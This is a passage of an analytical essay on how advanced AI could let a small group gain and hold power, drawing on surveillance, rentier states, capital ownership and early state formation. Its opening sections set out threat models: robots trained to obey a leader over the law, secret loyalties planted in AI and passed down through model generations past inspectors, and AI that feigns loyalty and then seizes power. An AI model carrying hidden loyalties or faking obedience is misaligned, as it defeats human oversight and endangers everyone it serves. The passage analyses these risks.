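The most direct method is to make an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. During a crisis, for example, a president might press the army to replace soldiers with robots quickly. As commander-in-chief, he can plausibly insist that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but don't make clear which comes first. When the president gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. Once he is in control, he can replace even the people who helped him.

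Someone could also build a secret loyalty into AI systems. The head of an AI company might first replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until the army bought robots that had it. This would be very difficult today, because it takes many people a lot of technical work and the deception that developers can currently train into AI is easy to find. It would become easier if AI did the development work and the company's AI was better than anything the inspectors had.

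A small group might instead keep the most capable AI for itself. It could use the AI to design weapons and build them in secret, or to hack into robots the army already had. Of these military routes, only the secret build-up would work in a country whose army had no autonomous weapons.

These routes need little force. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene. But a coup leader takes over a working state, where tax officials and traffic police go to work the next morning, mostly out of habit. A power that subdued a hundred foreign countries would find many of their officials and police unwilling to help, and would need far more machines to replace them. A successful coup in the leading country would therefore give a small group control of that country's power, but the group would still have most of the work of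 ruling the world to do.

### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

Getting AI systems to do only what their owners want is an unsolved problem. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Forethought considers the possibility that a leader stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might well succeed at first, until the AI systems took power for themselves.

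A dictator who doubts his human officials can threaten to punish them. The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that the threat of punishment doesn't work on autonomous AI, and that this is as much a problem for authoritarian states as for democracies. He concludes that no state can hold such AI to account. That goes too far for systems their owners can still retrain or switch off. However, a ruler who had dismissed his soldiers couldn't switch off the machines that replaced them without leaving himself undefended.

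Perfectly obedient machines could also make a regime easier to overthrow. Someone plotting against an ordinary dictator has to win over several officers, any of whom might report the plot. If a robot army obeys one person, a rival only has to steal that person's passwords or alter the software. A single flaw could give a hacker control of thousands of robots at once.

A ruler can't make his robot army safe from theft by one person without giving several people some power over it. He could buy robots from several suppliers and require three generals to approve any major order, but those suppliers and generals could then act together against him. Dictators have the same problem with human armies. Forethought's scenarios suggest that the people who build and maintain the AI would be the hardest to exclude. Svolik quotes Machiavelli's warning that emperors who gained power by corrupting soldiers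 became dependent on those soldiers. A ruler who gained power through a company's AI could likewise become dependent on the company.

The risk that a rival could steal control of the robot army threatens the ruler more than it helps the people at the bottom, because the rival would probably use the army in the same way. Frequent thefts might weaken the system, but a single theft would only replace the person in charge, as most coups have done.

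### How many people it would take to police the world

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, gives an idea of how much labour close control can take. It had offices throughout the country, some of them inside important companies and universities, and thousands of secret flats where officers met informers. BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's files, puts its full-time staff at about 91,000 in 1989, or one for every 180 of East Germany's roughly 16.4 million people. At the same ratio, a secret police force for today's world population of about 8.3 billion would need about 46 million full-time staff.

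That is far more people than serve in all the world's armed forces today, and more than a quarter of the American workforce. A bloc of a billion people could supply them by enlisting fewer than one person in 20, about half the share that some countries mobilised in the world wars. So a large bloc wouldn't strictly need AI for this, but tens of millions of its citizens would have to be willing to spend their working lives controlling foreigners by force.

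Automation would quickly reduce the number of soldiers and officials rulers needed, but even 99.9% automation would not bring it to zero. From a force of 46 million, rulers would still need 4.6 million people if machines did 90% of the work, 460,000 at 99%, and 46,000 at 99.9%. Each person who remained would also matter more. One secretary among 46 million can refuse without anyone noticing, but one of the last few engineers who can repair the communications network may be able to stop everything.

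The machines might be affordable. A force of 46 million people working 1,800 hours a year would work about 83 billion hours. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, those hours would cost about $1.5 trillion a year, more than half of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2024. At $1, they would cost $83 billion. However, today's robots can't do most of this work.

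A police state can also run with fewer staff per person than the Stasi had. In 1937 the Gestapo had only about 7,000 staff for more than 65 million Germans, and it relied heavily on people denouncing their neighbours. At that ratio, fewer than a million people could police the world. But many Germans supported the Nazi government, and people under foreign rulers might be less willing to inform.

The number of soldiers and officials rulers need also depends on what they want. Collecting taxes and keeping factories running takes officials who understand the local population, but keeping people away from a mine might only take a fence and some armed drones. If the rulers no longer needed anyone's labour, they could leave much of the population alone and use force only when people tried to reach something valuable or organise against them. Ruling this way would take far fewer staff than East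 Germany needed, and it might be crueller, because the rulers would lose little if people died.

### How much of the watching AI does now

AI is better at watching people than at any other part of this work. The strongest evidence that it helps a government stay in control comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. They used records of 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts, according to *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, a news report on the research. The companies that won these contracts then developed more new products for both the government and private customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen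 each other.

The incident records come from a database built on news reports, so better censorship could explain some of the apparent fall in unrest. The cameras also didn't prevent larger protests. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns. Within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions, although the protests probably weren't its only reason.

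Governments outside China use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems:

- Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States
- British police vans with live facial recognition
- SlimmeCheck, a Dutch system for screening welfare applications
- Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify people as possible targets
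- China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines police data on people in Xinjiang
- Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system

They found features that could help authoritarian rule in democracies as well as autocracies. In some cases, officials reused administrative data for policing or political punishment. In others, the people meant to check the system's output didn't follow the rules for checking it, which made human oversight meaningless. This weakens the hope that keeping people involved will be enough to restrain a government, because an officer can refuse an unjust order only if he looks at it closely enough to see that it is unjust.

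Language models could extend this surveillance to nearly everything people say, at a low price. If each person in the world speaks and writes 15,000 words a day, that is about 20,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) per person, or 166 trillion in total. At 10 cents per million tokens, which developers already charge for some small models, processing all of it would cost about $6 billion a year. Recording and transcribing it would cost more. The Stasi needed rooms full of people to open letters and listen to telephone calls, but a government with access to the data could now leave most of that work to software.

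Mistakes would be a bigger obstacle than the price. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 8.3 million false alarms, and somebody would have to decide which alarms to act on. Even a brutal government would have reason to care about accuracy. The threat of punishment makes people obey only if they expect to be safer when they do, so punishing people more or less at random gives them less reason to comply.

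East Germany also shows that information alone doesn't keep a regime in power. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, and the government had thousands of armed men in the city, but they didn't open fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance wouldn't have helped the government stop the march that evening, but machines that would fire on the crowd might have.

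### How far machines can replace soldiers

Autonomous weapons are much less advanced than surveillance. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight after a pilot has chosen the target, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. People still controlled those machines remotely, and any of them could have refused to continue.

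Remote operators may be less likely to refuse orders than soldiers on the scene, because they don't face the crowd and commanders can choose operators who come from another country or support the regime. One operator may also control many machines, so a ruler could manage with fewer people and select them more carefully. This could weaken the check on rulers long before weapons became fully autonomous. With remotely operated machines, Ceaușescu would have needed a few hundred reliable operators instead of an army.

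Policing an occupied city also involves work that drones do badly, such as searching buildings, guarding and feeding prisoners, and telling smugglers from shopkeepers. A drone can kill a suspect more easily than arrest him. A force that could only watch and kill might still terrify people into giving up protest, but it would struggle to make them carry out complicated orders.

An army of machines would still need people to support it. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts. AI can already do some of the analysts' work, and small drones need much less support, but all drones need batteries, spare parts and a working communications network. Many also need magnets and chips from supply chains that governments have been competing over. If workers at a battery factory went on strike, they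 could ground a drone army as effectively as a mutiny would, though more slowly, because the army would have batteries in stock.

Robots that could build and repair other robots would remove most of these jobs too. Until such robots exist, a leading country could use AI to make its police and soldiers far more effective, but it would still need millions of people to keep the machines running. A dictator could probably keep that many people loyal at home with good pay and privileges, as dictators do now. Doing so across most of the world would require a very large share of the leading country's population to stay committed. If machines could do all the physical work, the rulers would depend mainly on the few people who could change the machines' instructions.

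## What resource states show about rulers who do not need taxpayers

Most governments need their people's taxes as well as their obedience. A rentier state needs much less tax revenue because it gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Rentier states are the closest thing today to a government funded by machines, so their record gives some idea of how such a government might treat its people.

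### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, argue that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. Their argument has five steps:

1. States and companies invest in people because people bring them taxes or profits, or could remove them from power.
2. AI that does people's jobs better and more cheaply will become the main source of taxes and profits.
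3. States and companies will then gain nothing from paying for schools, wages or welfare, and will stop paying for them, as many oil states have.
4. People who earn nothing will have little to bargain with, and drones and AI surveillance will make revolt hopeless.
5. Most people will therefore depend on the charity of whoever controls the AI.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like these, the curse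 would be taking hold.

Evidence from resource states can test only the third of the argument's five steps. Even if all five are right, they lead to neglect, and a government can close its schools without yet holding anyone down by force. The argument also concerns only a government's own people. Foreigners already pay it few taxes, so the change for them would be that the leading country no longer needed them as workers, suppliers or customers.

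### What oil does to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule. The link held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities. Ross tested three explanations: low taxes and handouts might weaken the demand for a vote, oil money might pay for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil might not bring the social changes that usually go with democracy. The second matters most here because it connects resource income to coercion as well as neglect.

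Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparisons between countries can mislead. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from as early as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises. Of the 53 resource-dependent countries they examined, only eight fitted that pattern. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear relationship.

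Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that the effect appears after about 1980. They point out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, while four did in 1949 and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profit from oil in developing countries, so rulers there couldn't live off that money. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

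Andersen and Ross also object that comparing an oil state only with its own past doesn't show what would have happened without the oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster. From 1940 to 1980, countries in both groups became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with over $500 of oil income per person count as producers.

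This evidence shows a real but modest effect. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. Dating the change to 1984 instead of 1980 makes the fall 4.7 points. They think these figures understate the effect because they average in democracies, which oil doesn't seem to harm. They also accept that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), Ross reports that most published studies fit the idea of a curse, but that researchers disagree considerably about how it works.

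In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2011) likewise found that windfalls have no effect on the political system of democracies but tend to make autocracies more autocratic. Oil money therefore seems to help existing autocrats stay in power more than it creates new ones. This is somewhat reassuring if the first state to live off AI is a democracy. However, governments that could live off oil instead of taxes still needed soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

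The history of nationalisation also shows how much depends on who collects the income. A country whose economy ran on another country's AI would be in the position of the oil producers before the 1970s, with most of the profit going abroad. But it could not seize the source of that profit, as Iraq did with the oilfields on its own soil, because the AI would be running in a data centre abroad, for example in Texas.

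### Norway, Qatar and the Congo Free State

Three resource states show how differently rulers can use this kind of income.

| | Norway, since 1971 | Qatar, since the 1970s | Congo Free State, 1885–1908 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Oil and gas | Oil and gas | Ivory and wild rubber |
| Who received the income | The state, for its citizens | The ruling family and a small citizen minority | King Leopold II of Belgium and his partner companies |
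| Who was kept down | No group | Migrant workers, most of the population | Nearly all Africans living there |
| By what means | None | Employers' control over jobs and visas, deportation | Hostage-taking, mutilation, killing |
| Institutions before the income | A stable democracy with little corruption | A monarchy without an elected parliament | None that could restrain Leopold in the Congo |

Norway had a capable bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. It saved much of its oil money in a fund that Drago and Laine valued at over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But most of the government's revenue still comes from outside the oil industry, so the Norwegian state has never been able to do without its people.

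Qatar's citizens pay no income tax on their wages, and many have well-paid government jobs. Almost nine out of ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Under the kafala sponsorship system, workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs, and most also needed it to leave the country. Qatar abolished most of these rules between 2018 and 2020. Migrants still have no vote and almost no route to citizenship, and the government can deport them. But most came because they could earn far more than at home, and most can now leave. Pay therefore keeps this hierarchy in place at least as much as force does.

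Leopold ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, almost entirely by force. His agents set rubber quotas for villages, and soldiers held women hostage until the men met the quota. The soldiers burned villages that resisted, and shot people or cut off their hands. The population may have fallen by millions, although nobody had counted it beforehand. Leopold spent much of the profit on grand buildings in Belgium. Belgium took the colony from him in 1908, after campaigners exposed what he was doing.

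At home, Leopold II was a constitutional monarch. In 1893, while his agents were forcing people in the Congo to collect rubber, Belgium gave every man over 25 at least one vote. Belgium's institutions were older than the rubber money and protected Belgians from their king, but they did almost nothing for the Congolese, who were excluded from them.

Older institutions therefore help to explain who benefits from resource income, but only among the people those institutions represent. This seriously weakens the hope that a democracy would use world power well. A leading democracy could treat its own citizens as Norway does and still leave most of humanity unrepresented, as the Congolese were in the Belgian parliament.

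Some autocrats with no parliament to restrain them have looked after their people, so institutions don't explain everything. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

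Eibl and Hertog think Gulf rulers built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Oman's sultan began spending on public services while he was fighting an armed rebellion in the south. Fear of revolt also helped British workers win the vote. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would help people after AGI, because a ruler can take back what he gave once he is no longer afraid.

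The Congo also differs from the intelligence curse because Leopold needed people to work. He used force to make them collect sap from rubber vines that grew wild in the forest. A ruler with capable robots would not have that reason to use force, so people whose labour nobody needed would probably be more likely to suffer neglect or eviction than forced labour.

### Whether a rich ruler would simply pay people

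The treatment of Qatar's citizens suggests a much gentler outcome than the treatment of the Congo's. If AI made a ruler rich enough, he could easily afford to pay everyone to accept his rule. Paying 8 billion people $20,000 a year each would cost $160 trillion a year. That is more than today's world output of about $100 trillion, but it would be only 1.6% of output if output grew 100-fold. Few people with a secure $20,000 a year would risk their lives in a revolt, so the ruler would have little reason to use force.

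This objection holds only if output grows very fast. If output grew only tenfold, the same payments would take 16% of it, and a ruler would notice that. The objection also requires rulers to be more generous to foreigners than governments have been so far. Rich donor countries together gave about a third of 1% of their national income in aid in 2024, and Norway, one of the most generous, gave about 1%. Qatar could afford to treat its migrant workers as citizens for a few years, but not indefinitely at its citizens' standard of living. After 100-fold growth, a ruler could afford to include everyone, but he might not want to.

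Force would also be cheaper than the payments. Even at today's estimated robot costs, Stasi-style policing of the whole world would cost about $1.5 trillion a year, less than a hundredth as much. If world output were 100 times today's, a ruler could easily afford both, so the choice between them would depend on what he wanted.

Rulers often use both money and force. In February and March 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised his people about $130 billion in housing, pay rises and other benefits to keep their loyalty. In the same weeks he sent troops to help the king of Bahrain put down protests that the Bahraini king's own money hadn't stopped.

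A ruler can coerce people who have no other income by threatening to stop paying them. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024, which put their state benefits at risk. A government that ran a worldwide payment system could cut off a single critic or a whole country without using soldiers, so the payments would help it keep control.

The payments wouldn't give people power either. People could spend their $20,000 as they liked, but they couldn't vote to raise it, and the ruler could keep it at $20,000 while his own income grew another hundredfold. They might live better than most people do today and still have no way to leave or change the arrangement.

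Some rulers may also care more about ranking above other people than about having more things. Economic growth can't satisfy them, because rank is relative. But a ruler with trillions of dollars would lose no rank by giving everyone $20,000. Unless he enjoys seeing people beg, his desire for rank therefore gives him much more reason to withhold power than to withhold money.

The payment objection gives reason to think mass poverty and open terror are less likely, at least if growth is fast and the ruler isn't cruel. It is a much weaker reason to think people would be free, because freedom would require an income the ruler couldn't take away.

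### Who would own the machines

Owning a share of the automated economy would give people a firmer claim than a monthly payment. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, ask how such ownership would be distributed.

Trammell and Patel first explain why the rich have not ended up with everything. Capital, such as tools and factories, has needed people to use it. If there are more hammers than workers, an extra hammer is worth little and workers are worth more. When the rich accumulate capital, they therefore push wages up and their own returns down. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that this effect was too weak to stop inequality from growing. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right once robots can do all the work. Extra robots would not need extra people, so returns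 would stay high and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a distribution is, from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel's figures show how much inequality in ownership already differs from inequality in income.

| What is distributed | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
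| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares owned by Americans | Over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, as an illustration | 0.95 |

A country would have a Gini coefficient of 0.95 if 5% of its people shared all the income equally and the rest got nothing. Inequality might rise even further, because the richest people's share would keep growing if they saved more and earned higher returns, as they usually do now. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

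Inequality between countries matters more for a global hierarchy. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining imported machines with workers whose labour was being wasted. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or end when machines no longer need workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Minerals wouldn't make up for this, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would stay small for a long time. A mineral can still give a country leverage out of proportion to its price, as rare earths do for China.

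Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger share from the rich. They admit it would be very hard to agree on, because investors would move their money wherever the tax was lowest. At today's returns, an investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. If capital earned 100% a year, that would take one year. The country that attracted the most capital might grow strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to punish it for undercutting the tax.

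In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies to two of their claims: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to contain inequality. He argues that their essay conflates separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

Workers' share of income can also fall without their wages falling. In Restrepo's model, labour's share goes to zero, yet total wages never drop below their level before AGI. He reasons that any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and go on producing what they produce now, so the new economy must pay workers as a whole at least that much. If this is right, most people would still have something to fall back on if they refused a ruler's terms.

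Restrepo points out that the reasoning fails if workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy. It also fails if someone stops them by force. Even if people could otherwise support themselves there, a ruler who wanted obedience could fence off the land, cut the power lines or forbid the zone.

Property has the same weakness. In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists who write about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. Any forecast of who will own capital depends on the assumption that courts will still enforce ownership. Norway's fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which should give Norwegians a stake in the AI economy wherever it grows. But a foreign government could freeze that stake, as the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central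 bank's reserves in 2022.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep a say even if nobody needed their work. Power can also come from being able to destroy, and AI may put destructive technology, such as engineered viruses, within many more people's reach. They hope a society could find a milder form of this power that gave people a say without endangering everyone. A commenter on their essay replied that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state run by machines. If the threat did work, he added, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people at large. His reply is persuasive about viruses. A population that could cut off something the machines needed would have safer leverage, but only as long as the machines couldn't supply it themselves.

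## What early states and serfdom show about holding people down by force

Norway and the Congo Free State both relied on a valuable resource, but only the Congo Free State ruled by terror. Older institutions explain part of the difference. The history of the first states and of serfdom suggests that it also matters whether people can leave and whether the ruler needs their work, both of which AI could change.

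### States in places people could not leave

For most of human history, people lived in independent bands or villages. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro wanted to know why some of them came under states, meaning governments that could tax many communities, draft their men and enforce laws. He thought war had forced villages to give up their independence and that they hadn't done so voluntarily. But people have also fought wars in many places where no state emerged, so war alone couldn't explain it.

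In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, Carneiro (1970) compared the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru. Amazonian villages often fought each other, but rarely over land, because there was forest everywhere. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm about as well as before, leaving the winners no way to collect tribute from it.

In Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys shut in by desert, mountains and sea. As their numbers grew, they filled the valleys and then fought over the land. The losers had nowhere to go. The winners could kill them, drive them out or let them stay as subjects who owed tribute, which meant growing more food than before. Repeated conquests turned villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms, and the Incas eventually ruled them all. Carneiro calls being hemmed in like this circumscription.

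The chiefdoms that early European travellers found along the Amazon River were a difficult exception for Carneiro, because people there could leave for the open forest behind them. He answered that the riverbanks were far better than the forest, since floods renewed the soil every year and the water was full of fish and turtles. People who left would be much poorer, so those who lost a war often submitted in order to stay near the river. The Amazon is closer to the AI scenario than the Peruvian valleys are, because a country that refused the leader's terms could survive but would have to do without the leader's AI.

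*Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development* (Mayoral and Olsson, 2024) applies the idea to taxes in ancient Egypt. It argues that the elite could tax heavily when the land it controlled was much more productive than the land around it. Suppose a farmer grows 100 sacks of grain in the valley and could grow 30 outside it. A ruler can take up to 70 sacks before the farmer does better by leaving. If good rains raise the outside harvest to 60, that limit falls to 40.

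The same arithmetic applies to countries. If the leader's AI makes a country five times as rich as it would be alone, the leader can demand up to four fifths of its income before the country would do better to refuse. Even then, the country would be no poorer than if it had never used the AI. But if it had lost the ability to run its hospitals and power grid without foreign software, refusing would leave it worse off than it is today, so the leader could take more.

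Economists have since tested Carneiro's theory on much more data. *The Origins of States*, a blog post, summarises work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who measure circumscription by how much more productive land was than its surroundings. They find that circumscription is strongly associated with early states. On the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, trade, irrigation, organised conflict and inequality appeared soon after farming. In the middle Ganges valley, where people could easily move away, these developments took another 3,000 years.

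Other findings fit Carneiro's theory less well. Public works such as granaries and irrigation came before the state in every region where an early state formed, but in Egypt and on the Kachi Plain, signs of conflict between groups appear only after the state formed. Among societies without states, 76% in hemmed-in regions had public works, compared with 20% elsewhere. People who can't get away from their neighbours may have more reason both to cooperate with them and to fight them.

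Researchers still disagree about how the first states began. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, divides the theories into those in which the powerful set up the state to rob the weak and those in which the state solves problems that individuals can't. He finds that early states varied enormously, and that some had no officials and nobody in charge. *Early State Formation* rejects circumscription outright and holds that early states grew only where wild food was unusually plentiful. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory*, find that circumscription is unnecessary in one of Carneiro's later models, which explains how simple chiefdoms could arise without conquest.

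The argument about AI depends only on the narrower claim that a ruler can take more from people who have nowhere better to go. That could be true even if the first states began with people digging canals together.

### Crops that a ruler can seize

A ruler also needs something worth taking. In *The origin of the state*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) think the rise of states depended on whether somebody else could take the farmers' harvest. The usual account is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus supported kings and soldiers. Mayshar and his coauthors object that extra food would mostly have fed extra children, as it had among hunter-gatherers.

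Wheat and barley ripen all at once, so farmers have to store enough for the year, and a tax collector can find the store and carry it off. Cassava, a root crop, can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. This makes it nearly useless to a distant king, even though it may feed a village just as well as grain.

To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used records of 1,248 preindustrial societies, mostly from the 19th and early 20th centuries. Each society's political hierarchy has a grade on a five-level scale, from independent communities to large states. A state might have made its subjects grow grain, so the researchers calculated from climate data how many more calories a hectare could yield in grain than in roots, and used only the differences in crop choice that this advantage predicted. Farming mainly grain raised a society by a little more than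 one level. More productive land had no significant effect on hierarchy once they took grain's advantage into account.

The result also held up over time. After 1492, crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions and changed which crops grew best in nearly every country. Hierarchy increased where grain gained an advantage over roots, but not where only total yields rose. There is much less evidence on taxes, which comes from only 56 societies. Mayshar and colleagues accept that none of their tests is conclusive and that their statistics don't identify the mechanism. For example, grain might have led to states because people needed leaders to organise its storage.

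*State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (2025) used a different method, tracing how societies changed along a family tree of cultures. It found that grain farming probably came before states and that taxes tended to follow grain. Its data were also limited. *The Origins of States* raises a more awkward possibility, that people with nowhere else to go both built granaries and formed states. If so, states formed because people couldn't leave, and grain only appears to be the cause. Nobody seems to have settled which explanation is right.

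If Mayshar and colleagues are right, AI makes an economy easier to seize. A skilled worker's labour is a bit like cassava, because a ruler can't store it and gets it only while the worker is alive and reasonably willing. A data centre is more like a granary. It stays in one place, its electricity use makes it hard to hide, and a small staff can run it for a new owner. AI models differ from grain because stealing a copy leaves the original in place. A weaker country with the chips to run a copy therefore has a chance that a village with an empty granary didn't have.

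### Kemp's three conditions

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risks, combines several of these ideas in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse. He names three conditions that let a few people dominate many: resources they can loot, weapons they can monopolise and land that others can't leave. The few have little to gain from force if there is little to loot, and the many can fight back if they have similar weapons or walk away if nothing stops them from leaving.

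Compute fits the first condition well. The second is harder to meet, because small armed drones are cheap and many countries and rebel groups now have them. A leader would need a monopoly on something rarer, such as the AI that lets thousands of drones fight together without pilots, or the chips that run it. As for exits, states now claim nearly all habitable land, so a person can leave one government only if another lets them in. But nuclear powers outside the leader's control would give weaker countries an exit, roughly as the forest did for defeated villages in the Amazon.

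Some evidence counts against the condition about land. Schönholzer and François found inherited rank in about a fifth of the societies without states, and it was as common where people could easily leave as where they couldn't. *The Origins of States* suggests that rulers may have kept their position by persuasion, though it warns that the data leave out fishing and herding peoples. So hierarchy in general doesn't seem to depend on people being unable to leave. A hierarchy held by force still might, since it is hard to threaten people who have left.

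Heldring also found that communities with states nearby were less likely to be states themselves. He takes this as a sign that many people knew what a state was and chose not to form one. They could make that choice only because their neighbours were unable or unwilling to conquer them.

### Why landlords stopped peasants from leaving

Where geography didn't keep people in place, rulers sometimes used the law. Serfs owed their lord work, goods or money and could not leave his estate without permission. The economist Evsey Domar gave the best-known explanation of serfdom in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He drew on the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of how free Russian peasants became serfs between about 1550 and 1650.

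Moscow was at war with its western neighbours for about half of the 16th century. It couldn't pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates. But land was plentiful and workers were scarce, especially after Russia conquered the Volga region and peasants left for the better soil there. The soldiers had to compete for the remaining peasants with great nobles, who could offer better terms. The nobles wanted peasants to be free to move, and the soldiers wanted the government to stop them. The soldiers got their way in 1649, when a new law code let landlords reclaim runaways however long ago they had fled.

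Domar generalised from this that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. A country can have any two of them.

| What the country has | What it can't have | Domar's example |
|---|---|---|
| Free land and free peasants | A large class of idle landowners | The American North |
| Free land and idle landowners | Free peasants | Russia after about 1650 |
| Free peasants and idle landowners | Free land | Western Europe around 1300 |

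The reason is competition. Suppose a family produces 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 40 to live. Where land is free, the family can farm for itself, so a landlord has to offer nearly 100 and keeps almost nothing. If the law ties the family to his estate, he can pay 40 and keep 60. In a crowded country, an extra family might add only 42 sacks, and hungry people will work for about that much. Tying them down would gain the landlord only two sacks, not enough to cover the cost of catching runaways. He can live off the rent of his land instead.

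Domar thought free land led to serfdom only if a government was also willing to take away people's freedom to move. His theory doesn't explain when governments do this. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* builds a formal version of the theory in which who owns the land at the start also matters. If a few families own all of it, peasants can be free to leave and still have nowhere else to farm.

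Governments have deliberately kept people off land to get their labour. Partly for this reason, South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 stopped most black South Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. Many men then had little choice but to work in white-owned mines and on white-owned farms.

### Scarce workers are worth more to both sides

Domar's reasoning leaves out how scarce labour helps workers, since a serf who runs away can easily find someone to hire him. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky put this effect and Domar's into one model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011).

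In simplified form, a landlord wants a good harvest worth P. The chance of getting one is a, which rises with the worker's effort, and he pays a wage, w, only if the harvest is good. He can also spend money on force, g, such as guards and patrols, which makes the worker's alternatives worse:

- Wage: w = e(a) + u − g
- Landlord's expected profit: a(P − w) − c(g)

Here e(a) is what it takes to get effort a, u is the worker's outside option and c(g) is the cost of the force. Each extra unit of force lets the landlord cut the wage by one unit. He pays the wage only after a good harvest, which has probability a, so he saves a on average. A unit of force saves him 0.5 if the chance of a good harvest is 50%, and 0.8 if it is 80%. Harder work makes a good harvest more likely, so force saves the landlord more when he wants people to work hard.

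A shortage of workers reduces the food reaching the market, which raises its price, P. The landlord then wants more effort from workers and uses more force to get it cheaply. But the shortage also improves workers' alternatives, u, because towns and other landlords need workers too. That makes effort more expensive, so the landlord asks for less of it and has less use for force. Which effect is larger depends on how good the alternatives are and how easily workers can reach them.

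### After the Black Death

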